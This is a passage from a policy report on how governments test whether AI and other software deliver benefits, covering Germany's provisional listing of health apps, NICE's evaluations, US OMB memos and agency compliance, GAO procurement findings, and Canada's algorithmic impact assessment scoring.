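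So far the joint assessments have little to do with AI. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, by the Commission official Barbuto (2026), counts 18 that had begun by late June 2026, of which one was complete and three had been abandoned. The first two devices member states selected are heart implants, according to MedTech Europe's *EU Joint Clinical Assessment for medical technologies* (2026). The scheme covers only certain high-risk devices, so it will mostly exclude ordinary software for reading scans. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, wants evidence requirements to be proportionate and product selection to be more predictable.

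### What would carry over to welfare or policing

Most of NICE's procedure could be used outside health care. Before buying a fraud detection tool, a welfare ministry could write a scope, name a comparator and ask an outside team to review the evidence. It could also publish a committee's reasons for its decision and limit the approval to one product and one use. An outside team reviewing Robodebt would very likely have asked how often income averaging gave the right answer.

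Linked models would be harder to use outside health. For stroke, the researchers could rely on existing studies of what thrombectomy does for patients, and mainly lacked evidence of the software's effect on clinicians. Welfare offices and police forces often don't know whether their response to a flag does any good. In Dane County, bail itself seemed to change few defendants' behaviour, and Wisconsin did not systematically record how schools responded to its dropout scores. A model could not make up for not knowing whether the response works, so public services outside health may need direct outcome evidence more than hospitals do, although they have less practice in collecting it.

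Government agencies considering AI systems lack an equivalent of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The British Treasury has a possible substitute based on life satisfaction, but agencies rarely measure how a computer system affects it. Even without a common unit, an agency can work out what would have to be true for a tool to be worthwhile. NICE's manual uses the term *switching value* for the point at which a decision changes.

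The housing office from earlier in this report is a good example. Its tool corrects 1,000 more payments a year than random checks do, but it also suspends the rent money of 3,500 tenants whose claims are correct. Suppose that the tool costs £200,000 a year and that the council values each corrected payment at £500. The tool is worth having if

1,000 × £500 − £200,000 − 3,500 × h > 0,

where h is the harm of one wrongful suspension in pounds. The switching value of h is about £86. Councillors do not need to agree on an exact figure for the harm of going without rent money. They only need to decide whether it is more than £86, and for a tenant who risks eviction it almost certainly is. The calculation also shows the council what to fix, because without the suspensions the tool would be worth £300,000 a year.

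Assessors can judge some tools without a common unit. NICE can approve a product through a *cost comparison* if patients do at least as well with it as with current care and it costs no more. A welfare office could similarly judge letter-drafting software by checking whether the letters contain no more errors than current ones and staff spend less time on them.

Policing is the hardest case because adding up benefits and harms lets many small gains outweigh a serious harm to a few people. If a face-matching system saved detectives thousands of hours but led to three wrongful arrests, the total would justify using it as long as detectives' time was valued highly enough. Medicine has a version of this problem, and NICE's committees consider health inequalities alongside the cost per QALY. But a wrongful arrest may also break the law, and a large benefit elsewhere does not make it lawful. A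 police force would therefore have to set legal limits before weighing benefits against harms. The French practice of rating the improvement and settling the price separately may suit policing better than a single total, since a committee could rate the effects on crime, wrongful stops and officers' time separately and leave elected officials to weigh them.

Another obstacle is that evaluations are expensive. NICE's work on stroke software took more than two years, but it served 107 stroke units. An evaluation of a fraud model built for one council might help only that council. Councils that buy similar tools could share an assessment team, as the NHS does, and each would then mainly need to check that the results hold for its own claims.

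## Does it work to adopt first and demand proof later?

NHS hospitals may use three AI products for stroke while they collect the evidence that NICE found missing. Germany has applied the same idea, conditional adoption, to a whole class of software. Since 2020 its public health insurers have had to pay for some prescription health apps before the makers have proved that the apps work, provided that the makers supply the proof later. Most of these apps are not AI, and a typical one offers self-guided exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. But the scheme has run long enough to show how often makers supply the promised proof, and what happens to the money when they do not.

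### How the German scheme works

The apps are called DiGA, short for *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications). A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe one, usually for 90 days, or a patient with a diagnosis can ask the insurer for it directly. Before insurers have to pay, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) takes three months to check the app's data protection, usability and evidence. The maker has to show a "positive healthcare effect", which can be a medical benefit, such as less pain, or an improvement in how care works for patients, such as better-coordinated treatment.

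BfArM can provisionally list a low-risk app whose maker has only preliminary evidence. The maker must provide final proof within 12 months, or 24 at the latest, and BfArM should then remove any app that still lacks it. Apps in the higher risk class IIb, which the scheme has admitted since 2024, need proof at entry. This account of the rules comes from what GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, told the German parliament in April 2026.

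Even provisional listing is hard to get. Germany's health ministry reported that more than 200 makers had applied by December 2024, when the directory held 56 apps. Some of the other applications may still have been pending, so these figures do not give a refusal rate.

### What happened to the first 74 apps

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, and the insurers' report shows what became of them.

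| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start, with proof at entry | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Provisional at first, later removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |

The insurers stress that only 19% of the apps had proof when they entered. The makers' association counts the apps that have finished their trials, of which 34 out of 50, or 68%, became permanent. Almost a third of the apps that passed the preliminary check did not go on to prove a benefit, so Meskendahl and Bachmann's *DiGA-Report 2025*, published by that association, is too generous in taking the 68% as confirmation that preliminary evidence is a very robust indicator of benefit. About one in five of the 34 successful apps also became permanent only for a narrower use than the one they started with.

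Sources disagree about why 16 apps left BfArM's list. The insurers write that all 16 left because they could not show a benefit. *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) gives BfArM's stated reasons for the first 11 removals. Six makers had failed to provide evidence of an effect, one could not complete its study, and four had asked BfArM to remove their apps. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* (Stefanova, Skowron and colleagues) gives the same breakdown, although its percentages imply ten removals.

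A maker that withdraws may have expected bad results, or it may have run out of money. BVMed, an association of medical device makers, saw a draft of the insurers' report and asked them to delete or reword the passage on removals. The insurers kept the claim. It is narrowly true, because none of the 16 apps had proved a benefit when it left, but not all 16 had completed a full trial and failed.

Apps do at least get tested in trials under Germany's scheme, which seldom happens under ordinary market approval. According to Meskendahl and Bachmann, every permanently listed app has been through at least one randomised trial. The scheme did not prompt all of these trials, though, because some began years before it existed.

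### How good the proof is

Sippli and colleagues reviewed the 23 approval studies, covering 21 apps, that makers had published by March 2024. All 23 were randomised, and all found a statistically significant benefit on their main measures. The reviewers rated all 23 as having a high risk of bias.

The perfect success rate does not show how well the typical app works. The reviewers could include only studies that had led to permanent approval, because makers do not have to publish the others. Studies selected for their success would be positive even if the typical app barely worked.

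The most common problem, in 21 of the 23 studies, was how researchers measured the results. Patients usually rated their own symptoms, and they knew whether they had the app. In most studies the control group received its usual care and a place on a waiting list for the app. People who know they are waiting for help may rate themselves as worse than they otherwise would, which makes the app look better. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) found the same criticisms across 16 earlier publications. Many of those publications discuss the same trials, so they are weaker corroboration than 16 independent publications would be.

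Meskendahl and Bachmann object that the standard tool for rating bias, designed for drug trials, is unfair to apps. A patient doing breathing exercises on a phone knows that she is doing them. A fake app would either be so empty that patients would see through it or contain exercises that would help them. Also, only the patient can report pain or low mood. Sippli and colleagues partly agree, and ask whether self-reports should always count against a study in the tool's ratings.

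This defence is fair on blinding but does not address missing data, which the reviewers considered a serious problem in 15 of the studies. On average, 22% of people with the app dropped out before the main measurement, compared with 12% of the controls. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people get an app, 100 wait for it, and 40 in each group improve, so the app has no effect. Then 22 app users and 12 controls drop out, none of whom had improved. A researcher who counts only those who remain will find that 40 of 78 app users improved (51%) and 40 of 88 controls (45%), so the app will seem to help about six people in every 100.

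A cautious researcher would count every dropout as not improved, which gives 40 out of 100 in both groups. Meskendahl and Bachmann report that BfArM requires at least one such conservative analysis, along with comparisons between people who dropped out and people who finished. If so, the regulator has probably seen better evidence than the public. It receives the full study reports, which often exceed 100 pages, while the published articles contain only a fraction of the analyses. BfArM also does not publish its assessments of the studies, so outsiders cannot check whether it was strict.

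Oviva Direkt, a weight-loss app that accounted for 44% of all DiGA use in 2025, has somewhat better evidence. In its approval study, staff weighed the 168 participants rather than relying on self-reports. After three months, the app group had lost 2.9 kg more than the controls (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.8 kg). Sippli and colleagues still rated the study as having a high overall risk of bias, partly because a quarter of the app group had dropped out. Insurers had spent €102 million on the app by the end of 2025, so a larger and longer trial would be well worth its cost, but a maker has little reason to run one once its app is permanently listed.

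### What the insurers paid

Insurers spent €401 million on DiGA up to the end of 2025, including €171 million in that year. Meskendahl and Bachmann put total spending by the public insurers at €279 billion in 2023, so the apps cost them less than 0.1% of their budget.

The maker sets the price for the first 12 months after listing, whether or not it has proof. Makers' prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but insurers cannot negotiate until the trial is over, so they keep paying the maker's price and reclaim the difference later. For the 40 apps with a negotiated or arbitrated price, the average fell from €552 to €227.

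Suppose an app costs €552 per prescription, has a two-year trial and sells 1,000 prescriptions each year. The maker keeps the €552,000 from the first year whether or not the app proves a benefit. If it does, and the negotiated price is €227, the maker owes the insurers €325 for each prescription in the second year, or €325,000 in total. If the app fails, the price from the 13th month is normally zero, so the maker owes all €552,000 from the second year. The refund is therefore largest when the maker has just lost the right to sell its product and is least able to pay.

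Nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, according to GKV-Spitzenverband, and more than €25 million in claims over removed apps was at risk. The worst case was sinCephalea, a migraine app on which insurers may lose more than €10 million. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 at €690 and removed it after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker won an interim court order that put the app back in the directory. Insolvency proceedings against the maker began in February 2025, while the case was still running, and insurers had to keep paying for the app. It left the directory in January 2026, after another court decision.

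High prices for apps in general have cost insurers more than apps that never proved their worth. Insurers have no right to recover the €7.5 million they paid for the 16 removed apps in those apps' first years. They may also never receive €25 million in refunds, which would bring the total to about €33 million, or 8% of all spending. By comparison, they estimate that they paid €56 million more in apps' first years than they would have at the average negotiated price.

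BVMed disputes how the insurers present app prices. It wants averages weighted by how often doctors prescribe each app, and it points out that parliament created the scheme partly to bring new products into care quickly. The insurers' figure for levidex, an app for multiple sclerosis, does need correcting. They report that its price fell by 88%, from €2,077 to €248, but the first price was for a single licence, which their own draft described as lasting a year, and the second covers only 90 days. Four 90-day prescriptions would cost €991, so the price of a year's use fell by about half.

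The scheme has price ceilings, which are lower for popular apps that are still on trial. They have not restrained prices much, because the formula uses only the prices that makers set themselves. In 2025 the ceilings forced price cuts for five apps. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt, so the products most like those governments are now buying have no ceiling.

### Why the deadlines slipped

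The average trial has lasted 20 months, although the standard period is 12. The levidex trial took 29 months, five more than the legal maximum. BVMed argues that a year is often too short. It says that BfArM is sometimes stricter in practice than its published guide, and that overstretched clinics struggle to serve as trial sites.

That is plausible, since running a trial means recruiting patients, following them for several months and analysing the results. But makers also have a reason not to hurry, because they are paid the price they chose until the trial ends, even if they will have to repay some of it. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Either way, most makers miss the deadline, so it is of little use to insurers planning their budgets.

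People who use a product may also not know that its approval is provisional. GKV-Spitzenverband found that some makers advertised their apps' effectiveness as "clinically confirmed" while BfArM was still waiting for the proof. A patient who reads such an ad can't tell that she is helping to test the app.

### NICE's early use route

In England, NICE uses conditional adoption for products that look promising but lack the evidence its ordinary method requires. Of its 33 evaluations of digital technologies, 28 have gone through this early use route. The most common essential gap that Harmala and colleagues found was in data on effectiveness, which assessors most need to measure a benefit. Either nobody had compared the product with standard care, or the studies had not followed patients for long enough.

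NICE has still recommended some form of access in most of its evaluations. That overstates how lenient it is, because one evaluation can cover many products. The stroke evaluation, for example, counts as a recommendation even though it restricted most of the products to research. Harmala and colleagues count recommendations, not what later happened to each product, so their figures cannot be compared with Germany's 68%.

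NICE permitted AI for detecting fractures while more evidence came in, but refused the seemingly similar use of AI to read chest X-rays outside research. One difference is how soon a mistake is noticed. A patient with a missed fracture is usually still in pain a few days later and comes back, whereas a missed lung tumour can grow for months before anyone notices. Conditional use is safer when errors show up quickly, because the hospital can stop using the system before it repeats them many times.

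Germany and England also differ in who has to produce the evidence. A maker loses its German listing if it does not deliver a comparative study. In the English stroke evaluation, NICE's assessors had to suggest how to fill the gap in evidence, and few hospitals without the software were left for a comparison.

### What makes later proof credible

A deadline works only if it leaves enough time to measure the outcome. A weight-loss app can show results in three months, so two years is ample. Wisconsin's dropout scores would have needed at least four years to show an effect on graduation, and no education department is likely to treat a system as provisional for that long. In such a case, starting with a trial in some schools is better than adopting the system everywhere and promising an answer later. The rule should also settle what happens if the deadline passes during a lawsuit. In the sinCephalea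 case, the insurers had to keep paying. They could instead have paid into a blocked account until the court decided.

The price should be lower while proof is missing. If 68% of trials succeed, a proven app is worth the average negotiated price of €227, and an app that fails is worth nothing, then an app on trial is worth about

0.68 × €227 ≈ €154

per prescription. This is a rough figure, because an app that failed to prove a benefit may still help some patients, and the insurers also gain something from learning whether an app works. But apps on trial at the end of 2025 had an average price of €603, almost four times as much. GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. Abolition seems excessive. Patients would have had to wait, by an average of 20 months, for the 34 apps that later proved a benefit, and some small companies might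 never have paid for a trial without the income. A low provisional price, with a top-up once the proof arrives, would keep the early access and leave insurers with no refunds to chase. If the government wants to help small companies pay for trials, it can give them grants, which do not grow with the number of patients who take an unproven product.

Germany is also linking price to results in another way, which looks less promising. Under rules in force since February 2026, makers must regularly report how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. A fifth of the price is to depend on performance, which these figures can help to measure. But the figures have no comparison group, and people tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst, so many would report feeling better three months later with or without the app. Insurers and makers disagree on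 most other points, but both expect the reporting to create paperwork and no new knowledge.

Adopting first and demanding proof later works only if removal is a realistic threat. In Germany it has been, and seven apps left the directory in 2025, more than in any earlier year. BfArM neither sells the apps nor pays for them, so it loses nothing by admitting that one has failed. Apps are also unusually easy to withdraw, because a prescription runs out after 90 days and no clinic has reorganised its work around the product. A welfare office that has bought a claims system and let its reviewers go would find withdrawal much harder. Dane County kept its bail score even after the trial had shown no clear benefit.

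An agency can make withdrawal easier by adopting a system in some offices and keeping the old procedure in the others. This also preserves the kind of comparison group that NICE's assessors could no longer find. The housing office in the earlier example could use its ranking tool for a random half of its claims and keep enough trained reviewers to go back to random checks. The contract could end after 18 months unless the council votes to renew it, so that the tool would be dropped by default if no one has shown a benefit.

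## What do procurement rules make agencies prove before they buy?

Most of the AI that governments use is never reviewed by a specialist body like NICE or Germany's BfArM. The agency that wants the system is usually the one that asks for evidence in advance, if anyone does, under rules about buying and using AI. The United States, which has unusually detailed rules of this kind, rewrote them in 2025 to speed up adoption. Comparing the two versions shows which evidence requirements it kept.

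### Two memos from the US budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets AI rules for federal agencies by memo. In 2025, OMB replaced its March 2024 memo on how agencies govern and use AI, known as M-24-10, with M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). The main safeguards in both memos apply only to what OMB now calls high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for important decisions.

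| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Agency states it, and should not use the AI unless benefits "meaningfully outweigh" risks | Agency states it |
| Comparator | Alternative strategies, but only where the agency cannot quantify the benefit | Existing agency processes |
| Testing | Realistic tests should show that the AI will achieve its benefits, or the agency should not use it | Tests before use should reflect real-world outcomes and identify expected benefits |
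| Independent review | Reviewer has to confirm that benefits outweigh risks | Reviewer notes concerns and gaps for the official who accepts the risk |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, with written reasons and a report to OMB | The same |

OMB has not said in either memo how large an improvement has to be or what kind of study has to show it. But M-24-10 did attach a consequence to a poor result. The housing office from the earlier example would have had to test its ranking tool in realistic conditions. It would have found errors in 11% of the top-ranked claims, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random, and should then have dropped the tool. Under M-25-21, the office still has to test the tool and describe how it compares with random checks, but an official who reads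 that it is barely better than chance can sign to accept the risk and go ahead. Agencies do need a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but they decide what level is appropriate.

The older wording might not have stopped many AI systems either. It required an independent review, but most of its tests of benefit were recommended ("should") rather than required ("must"). Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, less than two months before the presidency changed hands, so there was little time to see its effect.

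M-25-21 is better than M-24-10 in one respect, because every impact assessment has to compare the expected benefit with existing practice. Under M-24-10, an agency that quantified its benefit did not explicitly have to compare it with anything. The new assessment also includes costs and expected savings. It still doesn't require a comparison with simpler options, such as the one-line rule that found almost as many errors as the housing office's tool.

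Both memos exclude software that only follows rules written by people. They therefore would not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's automatic fraud decisions, even though OMB presumes fraud detection in government services to be high-impact.

### Testing before the contract

A third memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers purchasing. It applies to tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and to renewals of older contracts. Agencies must test competing products "to the greatest extent practicable" before they choose one. When they run their own evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to these data, because it could tune its product to them. Vendors must also allow the access and time that an independent evaluation needs, which would rule out a ban on testing like the one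 in the law school's draft licence.

Such a test can take little work. Suppose the housing office's reviewers check 200 of the tool's top-ranked claims before the office signs. The margin of error would be about six percentage points either way if the vendor's figure of 30% were right, and about four if the true figure were 11%, so the reviewers could hardly confuse the two. The 200 checks would be 4% of the 5,000 reviews they do each year, and the reviewers would correct real errors along the way.

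A test of this kind measures only accuracy. M-25-22 has weaker requirements for evidence of outcomes. Under it, agencies should arrange periodic evaluations of a system's value, including its effectiveness compared with other options, and should decide in advance what would make them stop using it. OMB qualifies both with the word "practicable", so an agency that does neither can probably argue that they weren't practicable.

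### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards in M-25-21 for each high-impact AI use or stop using the system. They had many uses to check. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 at 56 agencies, more than double the year before.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps review colonoscopies. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent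 review.

Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied to FedScoop nor posted updates.

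The deadline had some effect, because a few systems went out of use. It is much harder to tell whether the remaining systems do any good. A completed field shows only that an agency says it has tested a system or written an assessment, not that the test found a benefit.

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing information about its high-impact uses, which numbered more than 50 at various stages. It had also retired the Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used for seven years, starting in 2019, to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond during immigration proceedings. An analyst at the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not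 helped as intended.

Some of the other changes made the record worse. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had listed. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

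The safeguards can come late, as the case of Mobile Fortify shows. Immigration agents use this face recognition app on people they stop, and FedScoop reports that they began using it in May 2025. According to the department's inventory, as quoted by MeriTalk, ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app. The vendor or another part of the department may have done so, but OMB expects even agencies without access to a model to test it by submitting queries and checking the answers.

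### When is AI a "principal basis" for a decision?

Agencies decide for themselves which of their AI uses are high-impact, and the numbers they report vary widely. Health and Human Services put two of its nearly 450 uses in the category and removed several it had previously included, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation. Many of the uses at Health and Human Services may be minor office tools, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to businesses, reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general said the agency needed to classify its AI uses better, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

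M-25-21 also made it easier for agencies to exempt AI uses from the high-impact label. OMB lists uses, including hiring, policing and access to benefits, that it presumes are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could exempt a listed use, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can grant the exemption by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasons only if it asks for them. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary of each exemption with its justification, but Customs and Border Protection did not do so for its identity tool.

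Agencies usually justify not labeling an AI use "high-impact" by saying that a person makes the final decision. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that Homeland Security relies on this reasoning to avoid the label and that the reasoning is fallacious. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave a more careful version, advising that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). In OPM's view, AI is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, which is consistent with M-25-21.

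This works for outputs that are quick to check. If the software reports that an applicant holds a required certificate, an official can look at the certificate and base the decision on it. It works badly for a ranking of 500 applicants. An official who reassessed all 500 would save no time, and one who looked only at the top 20 would be relying on the AI to reject the other 480. Green's survey of oversight policies gives little reason to expect officials to do the fuller check.

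An agency that says its tool has little influence on decisions can still claim that the tool saves time, but it can hardly also claim that the tool improves decisions, because that would require changing some of them. The agency could test the tool's influence by hiding its output in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its bail score, and measuring how much decisions differ between the two halves.

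### Waivers and pilots

Agencies have rarely used waivers, though these looked like the obvious loophole. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". At the April deadline, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers and that the Department of Energy was one of the few to use one. The department had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool did not need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

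Agencies issue few waivers because relabelling a system is easier. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year, while relabelling requires one written notice. While that remains true, a low number of waivers is very weak evidence of compliance.

Pilots are also exempt. FedScoop notes that most of the uses in the 2025 inventories were still in pilots or had not been deployed, which is encouraging because agencies could still collect evidence before they commit. The exemption is sensible in principle, since pilots can produce evidence about outcomes. But OMB sets no limit on a pilot's size or length, and it does not require a comparison group or even a measure of benefit, so an agency could run a pilot for years without learning whether the system helps.

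Waivers may become more important. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no end date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to waivers of the safeguards OMB requires. Those conditions do not limit waivers of department rules that go further than OMB's, such as the surveillance ban.

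### How agencies actually buy AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), covers too few purchases to represent all federal buying, but it gives a good picture of how the rules work in practice.

Vendors sometimes supply AI that an agency did not ask for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, found that software it bought to track building maintenance came with a chatbot. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but an agency that never defined a need has nothing to measure the benefit against, and its contract may have no terms about AI. M-25-22 only requires agencies to consider making vendors notify them before adding AI to a product they already use.

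Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, the four buyers and the Department of Commerce, found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after buying it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, said that well-defined universal tests do not yet exist. GAO also describes testing before purchase as something agencies are "encouraged" to do, although M-25-22 requires it where practicable. Busy agency buyers will probably read the requirement as optional too if the government's own auditors do.

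An agency's choice of contract can prevent it from requiring tests later. Emergency officials wanted generative AI to help communities write disaster plans, and they used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Its terms did not let them require testing after the award. Homeland Security had retired the tool by February 2026. Delay is a real concern, since Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product may be out of date.

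Other officials got evidence early. The managers of Maven, a military system that searches images for potential targets, gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. Veterans Affairs tested software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. In January 2023, before the software entered production, the department dropped it because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. A requirement to show benefit is meant to produce almost exactly this kind of judgement, and the department made it more than a year before M-24-10 was issued.

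Veterans Affairs then kept no record of the result, which could have helped staff working on its several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from buying AI, because their policies didn't require it, although OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge through a common repository. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change this. Recording lessons is one of the cheapest improvements available, and it can keep agencies from repeating a pilot that failed elsewhere.

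### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies more on general purchasing law and on advice. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body awards a contract to the most advantageous tender, judged by criteria it sets. It can ask bidders for trial results but does not have to. For contracts above £5 million, it normally has to publish at least three performance indicators and report on them every year. As an indicator, the housing office could choose either the share of tenants who receive the right amount or how often the software is available.

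Central government departments must also make a business case for major spending, using the Treasury's Green Book. They compare a proposal with other options and with carrying on as before, which is the right comparator. This is closer to a requirement of benefit than anything in M-25-21, and it covers simple software as well as AI. But the benefits in a business case are forecasts, and a department can get its money without having observed them. The government's guidelines on buying AI tell buyers to start from the problem instead of the technology, and the Magenta Book explains how to run a trial, but departments can ignore both.

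The European Union's model clauses for buying AI are a template that a public body can attach to its contract. A group of public buyers, with the European Commission's support, published an updated set in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Under the full version, the supplier commits to managing risks, using suitable data, keeping logs, allowing human oversight and reaching agreed levels of accuracy, and the buyer can audit the supplier. These commitments follow the EU's AI Act, which is mainly about safety and rights, and a supplier that breaks them is in breach of contract. But using the clauses is voluntary, and a supplier could honour every one without improving the buyer's service, so buyers who want proof of benefit have to add that requirement themselves.

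The clauses are based on a set that Amsterdam drew up in 2018. But it was a pilot on live applications that later led the city to drop its Smart Check welfare model.

### How strong is purchasing power?

The argument for demanding evidence through purchasing is that a buyer can do it without a new law. Governments are among the largest customers for software, and vendors have a strong incentive to cooperate before the buyer signs. Buyers do sometimes refuse proposals. The US Army, for example, rejected one to charge about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI targeting software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

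That refusal was about price, which any buyer can read off the offer, but judging benefit takes expertise that agencies lack. Officials at all five agencies told GAO they were short of people such as data scientists and software engineers. Veterans Affairs officials working on a system for assessing benefit claims had trouble even setting the criteria for choosing a vendor. An agency can't make much use of the right to test a product on hidden data if it has nobody to assemble the data. This shortage is a good reason for shared testing teams, and GSA has made a start by running several companies' models through a set of reliability tests before it awards long contracts for its government-wide chat service.

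Bulk deals could strengthen or weaken the government's ability to demand evidence of benefit before it buys. In August 2025 GSA reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that covered the whole federal government. A buyer that large could insist on evidence that no small agency would get. But a licence that covers every agency and almost any task has no particular intended use, so there is no specific benefit to prove at the time of purchase. The uses may not be visible later either, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form rather than use by use.

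Free or nearly free offers also weaken the incentive to evaluate AI systems before buying them. GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge an agency $1 for the first year, and that Google would charge less. A careful evaluation would cost far more than the product at these prices, so it looks like a waste of money. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot while its evaluation of the paid version was still unpublished.

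The price of an AI system is a poor guide to how much an agency commits by adopting it. If 10,000 officials each spend two hours learning to use a $1 assistant, and their time costs $50 an hour, the agency has spent $1 million on their time. By the time the vendor asks for a normal price, staff will have built the assistant into their work, and the agency will find it much harder to bargain or refuse.

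A free year would also be a good time to run a trial, because spare licences cost nothing and the agency can assign them by lottery. It could then use its ordinary records to compare finished cases and error rates between staff who got a licence and staff who didn't. M-25-22 applies when an agency renews an older contract, so OMB could require results like these before the agency starts paying the full price.

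## Do algorithmic impact assessments test for benefit?

Procurement rules apply when an agency buys a system, but an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) can also cover systems that the agency builds. US agencies write assessments for high-impact AI, but Canada's federal government has required them for longer and, unusually, turns the answers into a score. Canadian departments have to describe the benefit they expect from a system, but they can start using it without showing that the benefit exists.

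### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. It covers systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone can enter the country or receive a benefit. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive also covers tools that only advise an officer. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the rules by saying that a person makes the final decision, as US agencies often do.

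The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers even simple software that follows fixed rules, so Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software would both have needed an assessment under it.

A department fills in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, and it publishes the second version. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department takes to manage it.

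| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

### How the score works

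If R is the number of risk points, a system's score is

R / 169, or 0.85 × R / 169 if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, which determine what the department has to do.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who review it | Who can decide cases | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The software alone | Nobody above the programme's own head |
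| II | 26–50% | At least one | The software alone | Nobody above the programme's own head |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

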